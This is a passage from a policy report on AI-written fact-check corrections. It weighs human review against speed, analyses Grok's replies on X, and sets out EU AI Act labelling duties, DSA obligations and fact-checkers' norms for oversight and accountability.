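The gain in creative tasks could be chance, but the difference between creative and decision tasks probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one team's experiments on two decision tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people using the AI 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people using the AI 90%. People who were good at the task apparently knew when to ignore the AI.

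Newer AI hasn't removed the problem. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also covered AI alone, the combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35).

This is strong evidence against assuming that a human check always helps. But it mostly concerns people choosing an answer, and a reviewer who rejects a draft doesn't publish the opposite verdict. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and its reviewer performs like the participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment, catching 64% of wrong drafts and rejecting 27% of good ones. The reviewer would make the right decision on only 73% of drafts, while publishing every draft would be the right decision for 95% of them. Yet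 review would reduce the share of published corrections that are wrong from 5% to 2.5%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to publish a wrong correction than to reject a right one.

### Grok as the unreviewed case

Grok's public replies on X are a large-scale example of corrections posted without prior review. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. Most concerned politics, economics and current events.

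Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, sampled such requests to Grok from January and February 2026. The median answer came 59 seconds after the question. Of the 29,294 posts in their main analysis, only 3.3% had a visible Community Note when they checked months later, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. However, a note appears under the post itself, while a chatbot's reply appears in the thread below. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the median Grok reply received 44 views.

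Grok can also answer that a post is true, as it did for 51.4% of the questioned posts that it rated either true or false. Volunteers had also written 2,981 notes vouching for questioned posts, but X doesn't display such notes. This limit comes from X's rules rather than from human review, but it leaves many people's doubts about accurate posts unanswered.

Researchers have mostly measured Grok's accuracy by comparing it with professional fact-checkers, who often disagree with each other. Renault and colleagues found that the Grok bot agreed with fact-checkers on 54.5% of a sample of 100 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. A revised version of the paper, which Wack and Warren cite, used 188 posts and reported 57.9% for Grok-3 and 59.3% for the fact-checkers. By that measure, a 2025 model agreed with fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with each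 other. For the 2026 answers, Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge a sample of the same posts. When Perplexity could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Two models can make the same mistake, so these figures don't give an error rate.

Grok has had particular trouble with wars and pictures. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes its inconsistent answers during the June 2025 fighting. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and at other times answered correctly, citing professionals such as the Persian-language outlet Factnameh. That September, it repeatedly said the altered photograph of a White House dinner was real.

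When Grok gets such a picture wrong, no reviewer catches the mistake before the next person asks. Readers often can't check the answer either, because only 30% of the replies in Wack and Warren's data named a source or gave a link. Nobody appears to have measured how many people these mistakes mislead. Each reply has a small audience, which limits the damage, but Grok may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks about a popular post.

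### Counting the views

A simple calculation shows what determines whether review is worth the delay. Suppose a program has drafted corrections for 1,000 posts, each with 10,000 views still to come, and 5% of the drafts are wrong. A reviewer catches 70% of the wrong drafts and rejects 10% of the good ones. The rate of new views halves every 6.25 hours, so 95% of the 10,000 views are still to come after a half-hour review and 51% after a six-hour one.

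| | Views of right corrections | Views of wrong corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | 9.5 million | 500,000 |
| Half-hour review | 8.1 million | 142,000 |
| Six-hour review | 4.4 million | 77,000 |

The numbers are illustrative, and the half-life comes from reposts, not views. But the curve predicts that a note shown two hours after posting would prevent about 49% of reposts, close to the 52.3% that Chuai and colleagues estimated.

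The six-hour review prevents 423,000 views of wrong corrections, but also 5.1 million views of right ones. It is therefore worthwhile only if seeing a wrong correction does more than 12 times as much harm as seeing a right one does good. For the half-hour review, the threshold is about four times.

With e, c and f standing for the error, catch and false rejection rates as before, and s for the share of views still to come after review, the break-even ratio of harm to good is:

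[(1 − e) / e] × [1 − s(1 − f)] / [1 − s(1 − c)]

Keeping the same reviewer and changing only the error rate and the delay gives these ratios:

| Drafts that are wrong | Half-hour review | Six-hour review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21 | 63 |
| 5% | 4 | 12 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 2.5 |

If a view of a wrong correction does ten times as much harm as a view of a right one does good, both reviews are worthwhile at an error rate of 20%, only the half-hour one is at 5%, and neither is at 1%. Speed can matter more than thoroughness. At the 5% rate, a perfect six-hour review is worthwhile only if the ratio of harm to good is above about nine, and it beats the fallible half-hour review only if the ratio is above 23.

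If 5% of drafts are wrong, and a wrong correction does more than 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, publishing every draft without review would do more harm than good. Review should then be compared with publishing nothing.

The best evidence on the ratio of harm from a wrong correction to benefit from a correct one favours immediate publication. In experiments by He and colleagues, wrongly calling a true headline false lowered trust in it by about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. If belief in a single post were all that mattered, the ratio would be near one, and review would rarely be worth even a half-hour delay.

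X's crowd review does worse in this calculation than an editor would, because only about one in ten posts on which X's own AI writer submits a note gets a note rated Helpful. If raters took six hours and blocked 90% of good drafts and 97% of bad ones, the break-even ratio at a 5% error rate would be about 18. The real share of good drafts blocked would be lower, because some of the missing notes were unnecessary. Still, readers probably lose more from notes that never appear than from notes that appear late.

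### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that an unreviewed correction does as much good per view as a reviewed one, which nobody has shown. Slaughter et al. and Chuai et al. measured notes that people with different viewpoints had already approved, and notes with higher helpfulness scores reduced reposts more. If readers gave unreviewed corrections, right or wrong, half as much weight, the half-hour review would be worth the delay even at a ratio of one, and the six-hour review would need a ratio of about two instead of 12.

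In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by language models changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. This suggests that readers don't trust a fact-check much less because a model wrote it. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to it, which did not happen with Perplexity. Approval by a politically mixed group of reviewers may therefore matter most when people associate the model with one political side.

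Accountability is a weaker reason to accept the delay. A publisher can answer complaints and correct mistakes without reading every draft before publication. Review by X's anonymous raters also doesn't by itself give a wronged person anyone to complain to.

Rare, serious mistakes are a stronger reason for human review. Most wrong corrections about celebrity photographs do little harm, but a correction that names an innocent person as a gunman, or gives voters the wrong closing time for the polls, could do more harm than hundreds of good corrections do good. For such a mistake, even the ratio of 63 in the table may be too low. An average error rate also doesn't show whether mistakes occur together. If 50 of 1,000 drafts repeat the same false claim about the biggest story of the day, they will probably reach far more people than 50 unrelated mistakes, and a reviewer could have stopped them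 all by checking one.

### Reviewing where it matters most

These differences suggest holding back only the drafts that could do serious harm. A publisher could require approval for drafts that accuse a named person, give voting or medical instructions, or concern an attack still in progress. It could publish the rest at once and check them afterwards. Fact-checkers have proposed a similar division of labour. With a 5% error rate and a reviewer available within half an hour, the calculation supports review before publication when a wrong correction would do more than about four times as much harm as a right one does good.

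Serious claims are often urgent. A note about a polling station is useless if reviewers approve it after the polls close. Stakes-based review therefore needs people on duty who can act within minutes, which a queue of volunteers can't guarantee. If the drafting model decides which drafts are serious, it may misclassify a claim and skip the review that would have caught the mistake. Simple rules, such as holding every draft that accuses a named person for review, are safer.

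Reviewers can also save time by checking only what the model can't. Caulfield's agent could not read SynthID, an invisible watermark that marks some AI-generated images, so he checked a few pictures for it himself. Each check took about thirty seconds, so checking all 82 would have taken about 41 minutes. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis gives this approach some support. It found that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, a person might decide whether a post needs a correction while the model finds the sources.

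Reusing approved corrections avoids most of the delay. Caulfield found that many of his agent's checks led back to old fact-checks, sometimes of the same photograph ten years earlier. X already attaches some notes automatically to other posts with the same image or link, according to Slaughter and colleagues. A single approval can then put the note on every later copy as soon as it is posted. The program still has to detect when a new post makes a different claim, since a journalist who posts a fake photograph to explain that it is fake doesn't need the original's note.

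## What rules and norms govern deployment?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations that publish AI-written text about public affairs to label it as such, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. An organisation can therefore publish a correction without human review if it adds the label.

### When a correction needs a label in the EU

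The duty falls on "deployers", the people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. Lawmakers amended the Act in summer 2026 but did not change the starting date for deployers. They gave extra time for only one transparency duty, which requires makers of AI systems to mark output so that software can detect it. Makers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Text published before August doesn't need a label, but a draft written before then and published later does.

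The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the Commission's reading of the rule. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law definitively. Under the guidelines, text counts as published if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, consumer safety and cultural developments open to public debate. Most Community Notes would qualify, although a note about the date of a celebrity photograph might not.

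A deployer must meet two conditions to leave off the label. The first is human review or editorial control. Human review means that one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of the text and check its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text for reasons of substance, and does so in practice. Spell-checking, automated review, a written policy that nobody applies and quick approval without engaging with the content do not meet this condition.

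The second condition is editorial responsibility. A person or organisation must hold ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text, and the guidelines advise making their identity and contact details easy to find.

Many participants in the experiments on over-reliance would not have met this standard for review. An editor who passes a draft because it sounds convincing has given it only cursory approval, but an outsider would struggle to prove that. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the rule, organisations without established editorial procedures should describe their review arrangements and staffing, but they need not document each review.

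Changes made after approval can also cancel the exception. Suppose an editor verifies a 200-word correction, then has a model cut it to 280 characters for X. If the model changes the substance, the short version counts as unreviewed AI text until someone checks it. The rule is sensible because a model that shortens a correction can easily drop the qualification that made it accurate.

### Does a crowd of raters count?

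The guidelines give peer review and professional validation as examples of human review. Crowd rating is much harder to classify. The table applies the two conditions to four kinds of correction. Its last two rows are interpretations, and no authority appears to have ruled on either case.

| Correction | Human review or editorial control | Editorial responsibility | Label needed in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
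| Model's draft, verified by a newsroom's editor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model's draft, checked only for grammar | No | Yes | Yes |
| Note by X's own AI writer, approved by raters | Doubtful | Apparently nobody | Probably |
| Note by a hobbyist's bot, approved by raters | Doubtful | Probably nobody | Probably not |

Raters can stop a note, and some of them know the subject well. But X doesn't test their knowledge, and they can rate a note without opening its source. Even if a regulator accepted their ratings as review, X would still have to meet the second condition, which is to hold editorial responsibility for the notes. That is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that notes don't represent its viewpoint.

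X therefore probably has to label the notes its own AI writer produces. Its current label appears on the rating form and on a note's detail page, where readers have to click through to find it. The guidelines call for a label that readers can see without doing anything extra, so if X shows these notes to EU readers without an AI label under the post, it is probably not complying with the rule as the Commission reads it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and anyone can complain to the authorities.

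The hobbyist doesn't have to label the note because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. X isn't the deployer either if it only distributes what somebody else's program wrote. A reader could therefore see two AI-written notes with the same wording, only one of which needs a label. The Commission encourages platforms to help people recognise AI text in such cases, but the Act doesn't oblige them to.

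DiResta's election bot is closer to the newsroom example. She checks each draft herself and has publicly put her name to the project, so she could plausibly meet both conditions if she examined the substance every time. She works in the United States, but the Act also covers deployers outside the EU who foresee that people there will see the output.

### Oversight duties for high-risk systems

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 14 almost certainly doesn't apply to a program that writes corrections, though such a program would benefit from all of these measures.

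As the European Commission points out, a system can fall under the labelling rules without being high-risk. The closest category on the Act's high-risk list covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. The operator of a fact-checking bot would argue that it is meant to inform voters, which is a good argument if the bot treats all parties alike but would be weaker if it corrected only one party's claims during a campaign. The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

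### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms, including X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, to assess the serious risks their services create, such as harm to elections and public debate, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. A platform that publishes AI-written corrections to millions of people ought to consider what happens when they are wrong. The DSA doesn't specify how many people must check a correction or how well.

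The Commission has begun to apply these duties to AI on X. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into whether the company had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the platform. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that the investigation followed the use of Grok to produce nude images of women and children. Although the case doesn't concern fact-checking, it shows that a platform is responsible for the risks of a model it builds in.

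The DSA also gives users ways to complain. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's commitments on reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. These rights help users whose posts a platform has removed or hidden, but probably not users who object to a note, because a note adds text under a post and leaves the post in place.

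The EU's disinformation code, which includes commitments that directly concern fact-checkers, began as a voluntary agreement between platforms, advertisers, researchers and fact-checkers. In February 2025 the European Commission endorsed making it part of the Digital Services Act (DSA) framework. A very large platform that follows the whole code can now cite its compliance as a way of reducing risk, and independent auditors check every year whether it has kept its commitments.

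The code remains voluntary for platforms. An EU official told Euronews (2025) that the Commission "cannot force them to stay in". X had already left after Elon Musk bought the company, and Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact checking commitments* reports that other platforms reduced their commitments before the code gained its new status. A company can therefore avoid an audit of its fact-checking commitments by not making any, although it must still address the underlying risks in some other way.

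The remaining commitments also don't seem to give fact-checkers much influence. *Accountability in name only* (2026), which combines platforms' own reports with a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries, found that fact-checkers were still marginal and knew little about how their work affected platforms' decisions. Fact-checkers have a stake in that complaint, but reviewers who never learn what a platform did with their verdicts can't tell whether their review made any difference.

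### What professional fact-checkers expect of one another

Signatories to the International Fact-Checking Network's code commit to being non-partisan and fair, being open about their sources and methods, and correcting their mistakes openly. An organisation has to pass an independent assessment to become a signatory. These obligations apply no matter who or what drafted the text, so a fact-checker who publishes a source invented by a model has broken the commitment on sources.

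Organisations also set their own rules on AI. Full Fact and Faktograf, for example, require human review. Faktograf is based in Croatia, where the AI Act applies, and an editor who properly follows its rule on verifying AI-assisted work would also satisfy the Act's review condition. Faktograf published its code in 2025, before the labelling duty began, so fact-checkers had adopted much the same standard without legal pressure.

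Once an editor has reviewed a draft, EU law lets the publisher decide whether to disclose that AI wrote it. Fact-checkers have a good reason to disclose this, since they ask everyone else to be open about their methods. But disclosure can affect how people receive a correction. For example, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok. A publisher could reduce this problem by naming the editor as well as the tool, so readers know a person takes responsibility for the verdict.

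### The case for review from 29 fact-checkers

Bozkurt and colleagues give the fullest account of what fact-checkers think about AI-written notes, drawing on interviews with 29 people whose organisations operated in 41 countries. Most were not hostile to AI, and they already used it to transcribe interviews, summarise documents, gather evidence and find earlier fact-checks. They thought it could also draft notes, explain things briefly and combine several volunteers' contributions, giving readers some context where they might otherwise get none.

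The interviewees objected to letting a model publish on its own. One thought that AI could assist, "but human judgment should guide the final decision". The paper describes this view as widely shared but doesn't report how many of the 29 interviewees held it. They also wanted any use of AI in notes to be open. They criticised Community Notes for hiding who writes and rates the notes, and one called the system "a good idea that has been badly implemented".

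The interviews took place between May and September 2025, and X admitted its first AI note writer on 2 September. The interviewer asked about models that would "soon be integrated" into Community Notes, so nearly all the interviewees were judging a plan. They knew only the models of the time, which were weaker than today's. Bozkurt and colleagues recruited only people who already used generative AI, and interviewed them only in English. Fact-checkers who avoid AI might have objected more strongly.

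From the interviews, the researchers developed a model that divides the work according to what is at stake. Users flag posts, and an AI system sorts and routes them. Volunteers, with AI help in drafting and editing, handle claims that anyone can check, such as old pictures presented as new or misattributed quotations. They also handle claims that professionals have already checked. Professional fact-checkers take claims that are highly contested, need expertise or could cause harm. Volunteers can pass a claim to the professionals if it proves harder than it looked.

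The proposed model makes better use of scarce expertise than sending every claim down one route. The step for passing claims on is particularly valuable because, on X, a note that raters can't agree on usually stays hidden. Under the model, someone with the time and training to investigate could take it over, provided volunteers recognise that they need help.

The weak point of this model is the sorting. AI makes the first decision, so a misjudged post may never reach the person who would have noticed the danger. The examples of easy claims are also less safe than they look. The mistaken note on the "No Kings" footage was about exactly this kind of question, whether a clip was old. Sorting should therefore depend on what would happen if the correction were wrong, as well as how hard the claim is to check.

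Funding is another difficulty, because Bozkurt and colleagues want platforms to help pay for professional fact-checking, while some platforms are withdrawing from it. Nobody has tested the whole arrangement, so it isn't known how many claims would reach the professionals or whether they could keep up.

### How the platforms differ

X, Meta and TikTok all use volunteers to add context to posts, but they differ in how far they have opened the process to AI and to outside scrutiny.

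X lets registered AI programs write notes alongside people, subject to entry checks and daily limits. Raters with different viewpoints decide which notes appear. X publishes the notes, ratings and scoring code. Someone whose post receives a note can ask for additional review, but no editor at X can overrule the result by rewriting the note.

Meta's notes also need agreement between contributors who have rated differently in the past. Mantzarlis points out that Meta's old program forbade professional fact-checkers to flag false posts by politicians, whereas volunteers have now added notes to some such posts. Meta told Mantzarlis that it publishes an average of 240 notes a day.

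Outsiders can examine much less of Meta's program than of X's. In March 2026 Meta's Oversight Board recorded the company's promise to publish data on a par with X's. The Board understood this to include the full text of notes, the ratings, each note's history and users' requests. By early November, Meta offered only a page linking to about 40 helpful notes from the previous 24 hours. The page also exposed a fuller data feed, which allowed Mantzarlis to collect 6,519 notes over a month. That feed left out proposed notes that never appeared, which an auditor would need to judge how well the crowd tells good notes from bad ones.

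TikTok introduced its version, Footnotes, in the United States. According to Bozkurt and colleagues, the company planned to use both automated and human moderation. The software might remove abusive footnotes before people rate them, or it might decide which footnotes people ever see. The second arrangement would need much closer oversight, as the selection of drafts on X shows.

### The Oversight Board's advice to Meta

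On 9 September 2026 Meta announced that it was testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. It hoped the notes would eventually replace its professional fact-checking program there, but gave no date. The next day its Oversight Board, a partly independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement. The Straits Times reported this in *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), an article from the news agency AFP, which takes part in Meta's fact-checking program.

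The Board's two reasons were that notes could contribute to harm that Meta has a responsibility to prevent or remedy, and that notes often rely on professional fact-checks. The second reason also applies to AI-written notes. In the tests by DeVerna and colleagues, older models did far better when they could draw on PolitiFact's work. If a platform stops paying for fact-checks because volunteers and models can write notes, it may eventually deprive both of some of their best sources.

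Meta's main defense of Community Notes is that, in the United States, it now adds notes to twice as many posts a day as fact-checkers used to label. Even if this is right, the notes may not be on the posts that fact-checkers would have labeled. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found that only 3.0% carried a note. The equivalent figure for X was 20.5%.

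This comparison tests whether volunteers cover the claims that one group of professionals chose to check. It doesn't measure how much misinformation each system corrects overall, and Meta reasonably points out that its program is much newer than X's. But if AFP chose claims that could do harm, as fact-checkers intend to, many notes elsewhere don't make up for the gap. The unlabelled posts included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud.

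The Board's statement is advice that Meta can ignore. Its recommendation to keep both systems fits what Bozkurt and colleagues' interviewees wanted, although only the interviewees' jobs were at stake. Neither group showed that a combined system would work better, but even without a trial there is a strong case for keeping a system that the other relies on for evidence.

### Six norms and their force

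The laws, codes and proposals overlap on six requirements for anyone who deploys AI to write corrections. Only some of these have legal force.

| Norm | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A named responsible party | Binding in the EU for anyone who wants to leave off the AI label; publishing the name is official advice | AI Act and the Commission's guidelines |
| Disclosure that AI wrote the text | Binding in the EU for professional users, unless the text meets the review exception | AI Act |
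| A record of sources and edits | Voluntary | Fact-checkers' code on sources and methods; X's public data |
| A measured catch rate | Proposed | Research with planted errors |
| A visible way to get a correction corrected | Voluntary | Fact-checkers' code; X's additional review |
| Power to stop the system | Binding from December 2027 at the earliest, and only for high-risk systems; voluntary for AI-written corrections | AI Act |

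Voluntary commitments vary in strength. A fact-checking organisation that refuses to correct its mistakes can lose its standing with the International Fact-Checking Network, and that standing matters to its reputation. X, by contrast, can change or withdraw its additional review whenever it likes.

Stopping the system requires more authority than rejecting a draft. Raters on X can keep a note from appearing, but they can't halt a program that keeps repeating the same mistake across hundreds of posts. The program's operator can, and X can cut a bot's daily allowance. X operates its own AI writer, so no outsider can switch that one off. A newsroom can solve this more easily by deciding in advance which editor may suspend the tool and what would justify it, such as two serious errors in a day.

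The catch rate has the weakest backing of the six, although the value of the exception for reviewed text depends on it. The EU accepts human review in place of a label on the assumption that reviewers find mistakes, but its guidelines don't require anyone to show that they do. In the experiments described earlier, catch rates ranged from about a third to about four-fifths, depending on the task and the kind of mistake. Two publishers with diligent editors could therefore both lawfully omit the label while one let through three times as many of its model's errors as the other. Regulators could ask publishers that rely on the exception to test their reviewers periodically with planted errors and publish the results. A small organisation could do this with a few dozen drafts a year, though its figures would be rough.
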